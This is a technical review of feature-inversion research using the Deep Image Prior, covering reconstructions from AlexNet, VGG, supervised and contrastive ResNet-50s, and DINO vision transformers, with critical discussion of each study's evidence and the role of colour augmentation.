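Ulyanov and colleagues found that once the loss had fallen to a certain level during optimisation, it tended to jump up, and the image became blurred. The loss then fell again until the next jump. To correct this, they compare the loss at consecutive iterations and return to the previous iteration's weights if the loss has risen by more than a set threshold.

Their published code includes such a check for denoising. It restores earlier weights if the match to the noisy image worsens by more than 5 dB, meaning that the squared error has more than tripled. The feature inversion code has no such check and outputs the image from the last iteration. If a run ends just after a spike, the picture is blurred, and someone reusing the code could wrongly conclude that the layer had lost the detail. Saving the image with the lowest loss would avoid the problem. A learning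 rate that falls to zero probably also helps, since the last steps are then too small to do much damage.

Ulyanov and colleagues warn that the optimisation may not converge on some graphics processors, and they had trouble with the Tesla V100 and P40.

Some runs fail outright. When *Readout Representation* applied the method to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, the reconstructions were unstable and often a single flat colour. This happened across the layers tested, so it looks more like a failure of the optimisation than a sign that CLIP had discarded the image information.

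An inversion takes Ulyanov and colleagues several minutes on a graphics processor, compared with seconds for the TV method and milliseconds for a trained decoder. Every iteration runs both networks forwards and backwards, and the process starts from scratch for each image. Inverting one photograph takes 24,800 iterations for all eight layers of AlexNet and 190,000 for all 19 layers of VGG-19. Run times were similar in the 2025 work, where ten parallel inversions of one image at one layer of VGG-19 took about 20 minutes on a V100. These run times discourage people from repeating an inversion with different random numbers, which is the obvious way to see how much of a picture is due to chance.

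### Results for AlexNet and VGG-19

Ulyanov and colleagues show one photograph reconstructed from each layer of AlexNet with DIP, with the TV prior and with a trained decoder. They judge the DIP pictures "dramatically" clearer than the TV ones. The gap is widest in the deeper layers. At fc6 and fc7, the TV pictures are noisy, but the DIP pictures are often still interpretable. They don't comment on fc8 separately.

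They make more modest claims about DIP's advantage over the decoder. They call the DIP pictures at least as interpretable as the decoder's, and more informative because the decoder's pictures "regress to the mean". For VGG-19, they compare only DIP and the TV prior, from conv1_1 through fc8, again on one photograph. They report an improvement but don't discuss individual layers.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of 62 pictures made from one photograph per network, which the method's inventors judged by eye. They report no error measure, although Mahendran and Vedaldi reported one for the TV prior, as did Dosovitskiy and Brox for the decoder. The improvement over the TV prior in the fully connected layers is probably real, because viewers are unlikely to imagine a difference as large as that between noise and a recognisable object. The comparison with the decoder is much less reliable.

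The obvious measures for comparing DIP with the decoder each favour one of them. Pixel error favours the decoder, which is trained to minimise it. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the TV pictures had a much higher pixel error than their own, even from the lower layers, where the TV pictures looked somewhat sharper. Small errors in colour and position were enough to cause this, and they could easily raise the pixel error of DIP pictures too. Feature loss favours DIP, which reduces it over thousands of iterations, while the decoder isn't trained to reduce it at all. A fairer test would be to ask people what the pictures depict, but Ulyanov and colleagues didn't run one.

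The methods also seem to have received different inputs. In Ulyanov and colleagues' code, the features of a layer such as conv5 or fc6 are its raw outputs, before ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the outputs after ReLU and, for some convolutional layers, pooling. At conv5, pooling leaves 9,216 of the 43,264 numbers. Some of the DIP pictures' advantage may therefore come from the extra information in the raw outputs. This doesn't apply to fc8, which has no ReLU or pooling after it.

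The decoder in the comparison was also not the best one available. Dosovitskiy and Brox had since trained a new version with a more complex loss, which included a second network that learned to tell the decoder's pictures from real photographs. Ulyanov and colleagues acknowledge that this clearly improved the results, but they left the new version out because they wanted to show what a prior could achieve without a training set.

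Whether the DIP pictures are "more informative" depends on what one wants to know. They are easier to recognise, but a single sharp picture doesn't show the uncertainty that appears as blur in the decoder's pictures. When Ulyanov and colleagues filled holes in a photograph, they showed four results from different draws of z. For feature inversion they show only one picture per layer, so a reader can't tell which details would reappear with another draw.

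### The case for a handcrafted prior

The main argument for DIP over a decoder is that the detail DIP adds can't come from other photographs. Ulyanov and colleagues describe their prior as "not biased towards a particular training set", and *Readout Representation* (2025) gives the same reason for choosing DIP over pretrained image generators.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only bias learned from images. The grey pixel in the example above came from an untrained generator.

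### Maximising a class score

The same set-up can produce pictures without an original image. In activation maximisation, the goal is an image that excites a chosen neuron as strongly as possible:

x* = argmax Φ(x)ₘ,

where m is the neuron's index. Step 1 of the algorithm drops out, and the neuron's output replaces the feature loss. If the neuron is one of the 1,000 outputs of fc8, the result is a picture that the network scores very highly as, say, a goose.

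Ulyanov and colleagues again ran 3,100 iterations, with a similar generator but smoother (bilinear) upsampling. They also added fresh noise to z at every iteration. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.03, about as large as the variation in z itself, so the generator had to produce a good image from many different inputs. In their code, the loss is the distance between the class score and a fixed target of 300, which keeps the score from rising without limit.

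"Deep Image Prior" compares DIP with the TV prior on four classes (black swan, goose, frog and cheeseburger), using AlexNet and VGG-16. For AlexNet, DIP gave more natural and interpretable pictures. For VGG-16, the paper acknowledges that the effect "is not as clear" but doesn't explain why. A further gallery shows several dozen AlexNet classes, picked at random. The random selection gives some protection against showing only the successes, but the gallery has no TV pictures for comparison.

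A picture that maximises the goose score shows a pattern that the network strongly associates with geese, whereas feature inversion shows what the network has kept from a particular photograph.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly altered copy of an image that a classifier labels differently from the original. Ideally, the alteration shows what the label depends on. In *Using Deep Image Priors to Generate Counterfactual Explanations*, Narayanaswamy, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2020) built such copies by adding to the feature loss a term that rewards a different label. Their classifier was a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven disease groups. They matched the features of its first block over 5,000 iterations.

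With DIP alone, the label changed, but the alterations to the image were too faint to see and lay almost entirely outside the lesion. Such images, known as adversarial examples, give a doctor no information about the diagnosis. They also matter for feature inversion because they show that DIP does not confine the search to natural images. In the time available, the generator could produce faint, meaningless patterns that strongly affected the classifier.

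To prevent this, Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained a second network alongside the classifier to predict how large the classifier's error would be on a given image. A high prediction suggests that the image is unlike the training photographs, so they penalised it:

minimise E(x) + 0.02 M(x) + 0.1 C(x),

where M measures how far the predicted error is from a low target and C how far the classifier is from the desired label. The alterations then appeared on the lesion itself, in features that doctors use, such as its border and colour. For ordinary reconstruction of intact photographs, the extra term improved the result by only about 0.5 to 1 dB. It made more difference when the input was cropped or blurred. Plain DIP reproduced the damage, while the extended version produced a more realistic image. The improvement has a price, since the error predictor learns from the lesion photographs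 and so brings back some of the dependence on training data that DIP was meant to avoid.

Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021) extended the approach to other kinds of images in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, and also tried another untrained generator, which computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. They too found that a strong image prior was not enough. With DIP alone, a picture with missing pixels kept its holes even as the classifier switched to the desired label. Allowing larger changes often made the images unrealistic, which they attributed to the generator's many adjustable weights. They therefore began by optimising only a few of its layers, leaving the rest at their starting values, and added the others one at a time while gradually loosening the requirement to stay close to the original.

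## Layout, shape and colour in supervised and contrastive networks

Ulyanov and colleagues inverted only networks trained on labels. *What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) and *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) later used their method to compare such networks with networks trained without labels. Both studies used ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, so the networks they compared differ in training but not in architecture. Both found that networks trained without labels reproduce hue poorly, but the two studies got opposite results on which kind of network gives pictures closer to the original.

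### How a contrastive network learns

A supervised network learns to give all images of a class the same label. A contrastive network trains without labels and treats every training image as its own class, an approach called instance discrimination. At each training step, the program makes two randomly altered copies of an image. The network is trained to give these copies similar features and to give other images different features.

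Let q and k be the features of the two copies, scaled to length 1, and let kⱼ be the features of the other images. Training minimises

L = −log( exp(q·k/τ) / [exp(q·k/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/τ)] ),

where q·k measures how similar two sets of features are (1 if they are identical) and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.2 and there is one other image, with a similarity of 0.1. If the two copies have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.02. If their similarity is only 0.5, it is 0.13. Anything in the features that changes between the copies therefore makes the loss worse.

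The usual alterations are cropping, flipping, blurring and two colour changes. In Zhao and colleagues' settings, the first colour change, called colour jitter, alters brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 40% and hue by up to a tenth of the colour circle, about the distance from red to orange. The second turns each copy grey with a probability of 20%. It is harsher, because it leaves one copy grey and the other in colour in 32% of pairs (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

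Without these colour changes, known as colour augmentation, a network could match two crops of one photograph by colour, since they tend to have similar colours, and learn little about shape or texture, as Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planckian Jitter*. Zhao and colleagues report that a simple classifier using the contrastive network's features labelled 53.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly when the network was trained with crops and flips only, and 66.4% when colour jitter and greyscale were added. Adding them barely changed the supervised network's accuracy, which was 77.5% without them and 77.7% with them.

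### Complete scenes in the wrong colours

Zhao and colleagues inverted a supervised ResNet-50 and three contrastive ones (InstDisc, MoCo and SimCLR). The contrastive networks differ mainly in where they get the features of the other images that each image is compared with. InstDisc stores them, MoCo computes them with a slowly changing copy of the network, and SimCLR takes them from very large batches.

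They chose the last convolutional layer, whose output is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels. That makes 100,352 numbers, two thirds as many as in the 224 × 224 colour input. Each grid position corresponds to a 32 × 32 pixel block but also receives information from a wider area. The generator was the six-level hourglass that Ulyanov and colleagues had used for AlexNet, with the same kind of noise input. Each inversion took 3,000 iterations of Adam at a learning rate of 0.001.

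The contrastive networks gave complete pictures, with objects in the right place and at the right scale, while the supervised network's pictures were missing large regions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training. A supervised network can often label an object from its most distinctive parts, and then nothing in its training pushes it to keep the rest. A contrastive network has to distinguish one photograph from more than a million others, so any detail might help, including the background.

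They also measured the difference on 1,000 photographs, one chosen at random from each ImageNet class. They used perceptual distance, which compares the features that a third network, SqueezeNet, computes from the original and the reconstruction. The average distance was 5.59 for MoCo and 6.43 for the supervised network, and MoCo's reconstruction was closer to the original for most photographs. This is much better evidence than a few chosen pictures, but it covers only one of the three contrastive networks.

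The contrastive networks' pictures often had the wrong hue. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the range of possible colours is broad and training altered the colours so heavily. They don't discuss the supervised network's hues. A wrong hue may be left over from the generator's random starting palette, so it shows only that the features did not correct it.

Position and scale survive when hue does not, even though contrastive training also crops and rescales the images. The choice of layer is probably part of the reason. ResNet-50 averages the 7 × 7 grid into a single list of 2,048 numbers before computing the training loss, so training does little to remove position from the grid itself. Colour information in the channels survives the averaging and can still affect the loss, so training has more effect on it.

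### Lost regions and misplaced boxes

Zhao and colleagues made these pictures to find out why contrastive networks are a good starting point for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object. They trained both kinds of network further on PASCAL VOC, a standard detection dataset. The contrastive network, MoCo-v2, reached an average precision of 48.5, compared with 46.2 for the supervised network.

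The gap depends on how exact the boxes have to be. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Both networks scored 76.8 when an overlap of 0.5 counted as correct. At a threshold of 0.75, MoCo-v2 scored 52.7 and the supervised network 48.9. A box around only the front 60% of a dog has an overlap of 0.6, so it counts as correct at 0.5 but not at 0.75. A network that had lost the dog's hindquarters could easily draw such a box. In an analysis of the false detections, badly placed boxes also made up a larger share of the supervised network's errors than of MoCo-v2's.

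The link between the lost regions and these errors is plausible but indirect. Detection training adjusts all the layers, so the finished detector's features differ somewhat from those that produced the pictures. On COCO, a larger detection dataset, the gap disappears (38.7 for MoCo-v2 and 38.9 for the supervised network). On PASCAL VOC, longer supervised training raised the score at the 0.75 threshold from 48.3 after 200 passes through the training set to 51.0 after 800.

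Zhao and colleagues tested their explanation more directly by changing how training uses the labels. Their "exemplar" method keeps the contrastive loss but leaves images of the same class out of the sum over other images, so the labels stop the loss from pushing members of a class apart without pulling them together. This network scored 53.1 at the 0.75 threshold, slightly above MoCo-v2. Using labels therefore does not seem to harm localisation in itself, but training the network to represent all foxes alike probably does. Zhao and colleagues report no reconstructions from the exemplar network, though, so it is unclear whether the missing regions came back.

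### Fourteen networks and fifteen datasets

Ericsson and colleagues used feature inversion as a small part of a large comparison of pretrained networks. They downloaded one supervised network and 13 self-supervised networks, which are trained without human labels. They class eight of the 13 as contrastive, and the other five learn by grouping images into clusters. The networks were trained for between 120 and 1,000 passes over ImageNet, so they differ in much more than the use of labels.

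Ericsson and colleagues used the same inversion method as Zhao and colleagues, and an appendix lists the same layer, generator architecture, optimiser, learning rate and number of iterations. The images came from 15 datasets other than ImageNet, including flowers, aircraft, food, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Ericsson and colleagues don't give the number of images, but they show one from each dataset. If they used only those, each average was taken over 15 images.

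They computed perceptual distance with three networks and also the mean squared error in each colour channel. The table shows the supervised network and seven of the others.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Distance (VGG) | Distance (SqueezeNet) | Red error | Green error | Blue error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.2% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 2,788 | 2,917 | 2,903 |
| InfoMin | 73.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 | 2,592 | 2,403 | 2,594 |
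| MoCo-v2 | 71.1% | 0.67 | 0.45 | 3,179 | 2,514 | 2,695 |
| SimCLR-v1 | 69.3% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 3,224 | 2,667 | 3,223 |
| PIRL | 61.7% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 3,607 | 3,070 | 3,435 |
| PCL-v1 | 61.5% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 4,598 | 3,954 | 4,141 |
| MoCo-v1 | 60.6% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 4,073 | 3,044 | 3,512 |
| InsDis (InstDisc) | 59.5% | 0.71 | 0.48 | 3,971 | 2,734 | 3,394 |

The supervised network's pictures were closest to the originals on all three versions of the perceptual measure. Ericsson and colleagues found all the networks' pictures somewhat recognisable, and the supervised network's "much cleaner" in colour. They suspect that heavy colour augmentation taught the other networks to ignore colour, and advise caution in using such networks where colour matters.

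The channel errors only partly support the claim about colour. InfoMin has a lower error than the supervised network in all three channels, and MoCo-v2 does in two. Six self-supervised networks have a lower error than the supervised network on green. Averaged over the channels, the supervised network's error (2,869) is the third lowest, after InfoMin (2,530) and MoCo-v2 (2,796).

Channel error is also a poor measure of hue. If an orange-brown pixel, (150, 100, 50), is reconstructed at half the brightness, (75, 50, 25), its hue is unchanged, but the squared errors are 5,625, 2,500 and 625. A yellowish green, (100, 150, 50), has a different hue but smaller errors of 2,500, 2,500 and 0. Misplaced edges also add to the error. All the errors in the table are large. If an image's values were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a flat mid-grey picture would have an error of about 5,400, and for most photographs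 its error would be lower. The claim of cleaner colour therefore rests mainly on looking at the pictures. A direct comparison of hue angles would have been more informative than channel error.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally gave better reconstructions. The correlation with accuracy was −0.69 for perceptual distance measured with VGG, and −0.56, −0.11 and −0.22 for the red, green and blue errors. With 14 networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the green and blue figures are compatible with no relationship. Part of the trend comes from the supervised network, which has both the highest accuracy and the lowest perceptual distance. Without it, the published values give about −0.61 for perceptual distance and −0.48 for red, and the red correlation is then weak enough to have arisen by chance. The trend in perceptual distance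 looks real, but it doesn't show that accuracy causes better reconstruction, because the more accurate networks also tend to be newer and most of them were trained for longer.

This trend is a little surprising, because Zhao and colleagues' explanation suggests that a network specialised in recognising classes discards more information. But most of the networks compared were trained without labels. For these networks, higher accuracy means that a simple classifier can predict the class from the features more easily, and such features may also contain more information of other kinds.

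Another result fits Zhao and colleagues' account better. Ericsson and colleagues covered each part of an image in turn with a 10 by 10 pixel mask and recorded how much the features changed. The change was above average over 43.9% of the image for the supervised network and between 45% and 50% for most of the others, which suggests that the supervised features depend on somewhat smaller regions. However, InfoMin had an even lower share (43.7%) and its reconstructions were among the best, so a concentrated response evidently does not prevent a good reconstruction.

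### Why the studies disagree

| | Zhao and colleagues | Ericsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised networks inverted | 3 | 13 |
| Images measured | 1,000 ImageNet photographs | unstated number from 15 other datasets |
| SqueezeNet distance, MoCo | 5.59 | 0.53 (v1), 0.45 (v2) |
| SqueezeNet distance, supervised | 6.43 | 0.37 |
| Closer to the original | MoCo | supervised |

Both studies used the same layer, generator and number of iterations, so these can't explain the disagreement. Several other differences might, but neither study tested them, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

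The two studies' results may differ because of how they measured distance. Both report using SqueezeNet and the same perceptual distance, but one set of values is more than ten times as large as the other. Poorer pictures alone are unlikely to cause such a gap. The studies probably computed different versions of the distance, for example with and without the weights that tune it to human judgements. These versions could weigh a missing region and a wrong colour differently. If supervised networks lose regions and contrastive networks lose hue, the choice of version could determine which of them scores better.

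The networks were also different. In Ericsson and colleagues' results, the SqueezeNet distance between the two versions of MoCo is 0.08, the same as between MoCo-v2 and the supervised network. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which version of MoCo they inverted.

Ericsson and colleagues used a standard supervised network trained with only mild colour augmentation. Zhao and colleagues trained several supervised networks, and the one in their main detection comparison was trained with the full set of augmentations used for contrastive training, including colour jitter and greyscale. If they also used that network for the pictures, it may have lost some of the colour information that gave Ericsson and colleagues' network its advantage.

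The choice of test images may also matter. Both kinds of network learned from ImageNet, but only Zhao and colleagues tested them on ImageNet images. A supervised network may discard the most information from images it can classify confidently, and it has learned no class for satellite images or skin lesions. If Ericsson and colleagues used just 15 images, a few unusual ones could also have shifted the averages.

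Neither study reports how closely the features matched at the end of the run. Ulyanov and colleagues used 10,000 iterations for VGG-19, and 3,000 may not be enough for ResNet-50. If one kind of network's features take longer to match, its pictures will look worse even if the features contain just as much information.

For ImageNet photographs, Zhao and colleagues' MoCo result is the more reliable of the two because it is based on 1,000 images. It doesn't show that contrastive networks in general keep more, since Ericsson and colleagues found larger differences among the self-supervised networks than between the best of them and the supervised one.

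### Does colour augmentation remove the hue?

Both studies attribute the poor hues to colour augmentation, but neither could test this. Ericsson and colleagues' 13 self-supervised networks were all trained with colour jitter, so they had none without it for comparison. PIRL was the only one trained without greyscale augmentation, and its average channel error (3,371) is almost the same as that of InsDis (3,366), which was trained for the same length of time. This is weak evidence about the effect of greyscale, because channel error is a poor measure of hue.

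A proper test requires networks that differ only in their augmentation. In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021), Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales trained three such ResNet-50s with the MoCo-v2 method. One used all the usual augmentations, one only crops and flips, and one only colour changes and blur. They then altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the features before and after, where 1 means the features still point in the same direction.

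| Network | Similarity after a hue change | Similarity after conversion to grey |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, all alterations | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Contrastive, crops and flips only | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive, colour changes and blur only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Supervised | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.81 |

This is strong evidence for the explanation. Without colour augmentation, a contrastive network reacts to hue more than the supervised network does, so the lack of labels can't explain why the ordinary contrastive network is insensitive to it. The effect also appears with real changes in lighting. For photographs of textures under lamps of different colours, the similarity was 0.97 for the network trained with all the alterations and 0.78 for the one trained with only crops and flips. After a random crop, the first network's similarity was only 0.19, which helps to explain why its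 reconstructions could keep position and scale.

The table also suggests how strongly feature inversion penalises a wrong hue. For features of length 1, the squared distance between the original and changed features is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity. A wrong hue therefore adds about 0.14 to the feature loss of the ordinary contrastive network, 0.72 to that of the supervised network and 1.16 to that of the network trained with crops and flips only. Correcting the hue lowers the loss about five times as much for the supervised network as for the ordinary contrastive one. These figures are only a rough guide, since inversion uses the whole grid without rescaling the features.

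Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, varied the strength of the colour jitter instead of switching it on and off. They trained smaller networks with SimSiam, which matches altered copies of an image without comparing them with other images. They estimated that the features shared less information with each image's colour histogram as the jitter grew stronger. Accuracy in recognising flowers and food, for which colour is useful, also fell. Adding a second training task, predicting how the two copies differed in crop and colour, raised flower accuracy from 59.2% to 72.2%. Because the task also covered crops, colour may not account for the whole gain.

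The greyscale step may do more of the damage than jitter. Zini and colleagues, who also used SimSiam, measured how much each neuron in the last layer depends on colour:

α = 1 − (response to grey versions of image patches) / (response to the colour versions),

using the patches that excite the neuron most. A neuron with a total response of 10 to the colour patches and 7 to the grey ones has an α of 0.3. They count a neuron as highly colour-selective above 0.25 and as practically colour-blind below 0.1. Standard colour augmentation left far fewer colour-selective neurons than the alternatives did, and dropping only the greyscale step brought many of them back.

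The same pattern appeared in their accuracy figures for 32-pixel images. Compared with no colour augmentation, jitter alone made almost no difference, raising accuracy from 36.5% to 37.0% on flowers and from 41.9% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of mixed everyday objects. Adding greyscale to jitter lowered accuracy on flowers to 30.0% but raised it on CIFAR-100 to 59.9%. With 224-pixel images, though, standard augmentation did well even on flowers, scoring 93.2% against 90.3% for a gentler colour change that Zini and colleagues had designed to imitate natural lighting. They suppose that shape and texture are enough to identify a flower at that size. Accuracy on flowers is therefore an unreliable substitute for measuring colour directly.

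Colour augmentation has a similar effect in supervised training. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), a supervised ResNet-18 trained on flowers with hue jitter kept its accuracy over a wider range of hue shifts, and stronger jitter widened the range further. *The Influences of Color and Shape Features in Visual Contrastive Learning* (2023) found that contrastive networks lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the colours changed, as expected, but concluded that contrastive networks' features as a whole depended more on colour. A network can apparently become less sensitive to the colour changes used in training and still rely on colour in general.

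### Faint colour or no colour

A network can react weakly to colour and still retain information about it. In their 2021 study, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales also predicted the colours in computer-generated scenes from the features, scoring the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average. The network trained with only colour changes and blur was trained almost entirely to ignore colour, yet its features gave an R² of 0.56 for the object's colour, 0.22 for the spotlight's and 0.88 for the background's. Features from the network trained on crops and flips gave 0.93, 0.91 and 1.00.

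Wang, Quercia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation*, predicted the colour jitter settings from self-supervised features with an R² between 0.87 and 0.94. But those networks had an extra training task that encouraged them to retain information about how an image had been altered, so ordinary contrastive networks may well do worse.

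Recent work on vision transformers is further evidence that colour loss is not a general property of training without labels. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) showed 330 coloured spheres to eleven such networks and compared the distances between the networks' features with a model of how people name colours. The smaller version of DINOv2, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for a supervised network of similar size. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had the highest correlation, 0.67. Their task requires colour, and their training involves no colour augmentation. The ranking is consistent with the training task determining how much colour survives, but Igali and Shamoi call it an association because the networks also differ in their training data and other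 respects.

*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) likewise found that DINOv2's features distinguish sharply between hues, and that this sharpness often varies across the colour range as human discrimination does. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that linear classifiers predicted colour from the features of five networks, including DINOv2. A classifier could predict "yellow" from features that identify a banana, without using its visible colour. But accuracy fell when the visible colour was removed, so the classifiers must have relied at least partly on the colour in the image.

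These results are compatible with the wrong hues in the DIP pictures. Igali and Shamoi's correlation uses only the order of the distances, and their spheres differ only in colour, so even a very small colour signal can produce a high correlation. Linear classifiers can also detect a weak signal that feature inversion misses, as the search with the TV prior probably did in AlexNet's last layers. On ordinary photographs, which vary in much more than colour, Igali and Shamoi found that the larger DINOv2 was the least accurate of the eleven networks on background colour.

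The wrong hues are therefore good evidence that colour has little weight in a contrastive network's features, but not that it is absent. Colour augmentation is very probably the main cause of that low weight. The remaining test is to invert contrastive networks trained with and without it, such as those from *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, using several random starts for each image. If the explanation is right, the hues should vary between runs for the network trained with colour augmentation and be consistently correct for the one trained with only crops and flips.

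## Structure and appearance in vision transformers

A layer of a vision transformer computes several sets of numbers that can preserve different aspects of the image, whereas a layer of a convolutional network has only one output to invert. Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2022), in *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer*, used DIP to invert two of these sets. Inverting one reproduced the original photograph, while inverting the other reproduced its textures and object parts in a different arrangement. They then built an image-editing method on this difference, which tests their interpretation of the reconstructions in a way that the work on ResNet-50 did not.

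### Tokens, queries, keys and values

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches that don't overlap and turns each patch into a list of numbers, its token. It adds a second list of numbers, the position embedding, to each token to mark where the patch was. It also includes one extra token, the [CLS] (class) token, that belongs to no patch. After the last layer, the network computes its final output from [CLS] alone.

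The tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. As *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) sets out, the layer then computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Each token receives the average of all the values, weighted by its row of A. A patch therefore contributes most to the tokens whose queries match its key.

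Suppose an image has two patches with the values (4, 0) and (0, 4), and [CLS] gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Ignoring its own value, [CLS] receives (3, 1). Without position embeddings, each patch keeps its key and value when the two swap places, so [CLS] still receives (3, 1). Only position embeddings can make the result depend on the arrangement. They allow [CLS] to record layout, but the attention formula does not force it to.

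At each layer, one could invert the [CLS] token, the patch tokens, or the queries, keys or values. Tumanyan and colleagues chose [CLS] and the keys of DINO-ViT, a transformer trained without labels to give the same output for two altered copies of an image. The version they used has 12 layers and divides the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image has 784 patches. Each token or key has 768 numbers. The keys of one layer therefore contain 602,112 numbers, four times as many as the image, which is enough to hold everything in it. [CLS] has to lose a great deal because it has only one number for every 196 in the image.

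### How the pictures were made

Tumanyan and colleagues used DIP in its usual form, with an untrained convolutional generator and fixed random noise z as its input. They inverted either the [CLS] token or the keys. The online supplement to *Splicing ViT Features for Semantic Appearance Transfer* also includes inversions that adjust the pixels directly, without DIP, and these did not yield a meaningful picture from either the keys or [CLS].

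The paper's appendix describes the network for image editing but not the settings for inversion, which appear in later work that reuses the method. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) ran the same code with a different loss in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. They report using a U-Net generator and 20,000 iterations, with fresh noise added to z each time. The noise has a variance of 10 for the first 10,000 iterations, 2 for the next 5,000 and 0.5 for the rest. Since z has a variance of 1, z accounts for only an eleventh of the input's variance at first, then a third, and finally two thirds. Early on, the generator has to produce a picture that fits almost regardless of its input, which probably favours broad structure over detail.

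### Appearance without a fixed layout

Images reconstructed from the [CLS] token show mostly local texture in early layers. Larger elements such as object parts emerge in deeper layers. When Tumanyan and colleagues repeated the inversion of the same image, the overall content stayed similar, but parts were stretched, deformed or flipped differently in each run. They conclude that [CLS] encodes appearance in a "spatially flexible manner".

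As with Mahendran and Vedaldi's repeated runs, the differences between runs are evidence of invariance only if every run matches the features about equally well. Tumanyan and colleagues don't report the feature loss for each run, so some of the variation could come from runs that stopped before they found a close match.

DINO's training gives an independent reason to believe these results. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) points out that this training makes [CLS] insensitive to changes such as cropping and flipping. The same study repeated the experiment on a newer network, DINOv2. The [CLS] token again gave the right texture and general content, but a dog's pose and position were wrong. The study also inverted DINOv2's four register tokens, extra tokens that, like [CLS], belong to no patch. These preserved slightly more structure but still misplaced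 objects. The study aimed to compress images, and because of these results it compressed the patch tokens instead of reusing the global ones.

The blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* gets this result without a convolutional generator. It uses an untrained transformer to invert the 384-number [CLS] token of a small DINOv3 network. Four runs on each of three photographs produced recognisable mountains, bridges and forest paths, but with objects misplaced or duplicated. These errors are weaker evidence about layout than they seem, because the optimiser compared random crops of the picture with the target. This rewards pictures whose parts all resemble the whole scene, which encourages duplication. The post attributes much of the difference from the originals to its method of generating images.

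Erasing the [CLS] token tests whether the patch tokens need it for spatial tasks. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) set [CLS] to zero in three networks. The score for dividing an image into labelled regions stayed at 72.3% in DINOv2 with registers and fell from 83.4% to 82.8% in DINOv3. In DINOv2 without registers, it fell from 72.0% to 46.1%. The original DINO has no registers either, so its patch tokens may also depend on [CLS]. But zeroing a token can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to what the token contains, as the paper's title implies for registers.

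### The keys and their self-similarity

Tumanyan and colleagues got a very different result with the keys from the last layer, from which they could still reconstruct the original image. This surprised them because earlier work had shown that these keys encode high-level information such as object parts. The same contrast exists in ResNet-50, where the last grid keeps information about position, but averaging over the grid removes this information. Inversions of a transformer trained on labels also contained detailed information about the image but were noisier.

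Since the keys preserve appearance as well as layout, Tumanyan and colleagues needed another way to isolate structure. They used self-similarity, the table of cosine similarities between every pair of keys:

S_ij = cos(k_i, k_j).

By construction, S records which patches are alike but not what they look like. For example, two patches with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, and so do two patches with keys (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6).

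S does not automatically exclude texture. If a zebra's black and white stripes had very different keys, S would contain the stripe pattern. Whether it does depends on the network, and the evidence here comes from a visualisation of S rather than an inversion. Tumanyan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to reduce S to its three leading components, and displayed these as colours. The stripes largely disappeared, while a polar bear's legs and body appeared as distinct parts despite having the same texture. Three components are only a small part of S, so the stripes could still be present in the others. The keys themselves must retain some trace of the stripes, or the image could not be reconstructed from them.

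A later experiment supports the same interpretation, using image search instead of image generation. Tumanyan, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Structure and Appearance in ViT Feature Space*, searched for the photographs most similar to a picture of a dog. Comparing the patch features directly returned dogs with a similar layout and a very similar appearance, while comparing a coarse version of S returned images with a similar layout but varied appearances.

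### Appearance transfer as a test

If [CLS] holds appearance and S holds structure, it should be possible to combine the [CLS] token of one photograph with the S of another. Tumanyan and colleagues' method, Splice, does this with an untrained U-Net that receives the structure photograph as input, instead of noise. For each pair of photographs, it adjusts the U-Net's weights to minimise

L = L_app + 0.1 L_structure + 0.1 L_id.

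The first term is the distance between the [CLS] tokens of the output and the appearance photograph. The second is the distance between the output's S and the structure photograph's S. The third penalises changes to the appearance photograph's keys when the network receives that photograph as input. A run takes 2,000 iterations, or about 20 minutes for a 512 by 512 pair.

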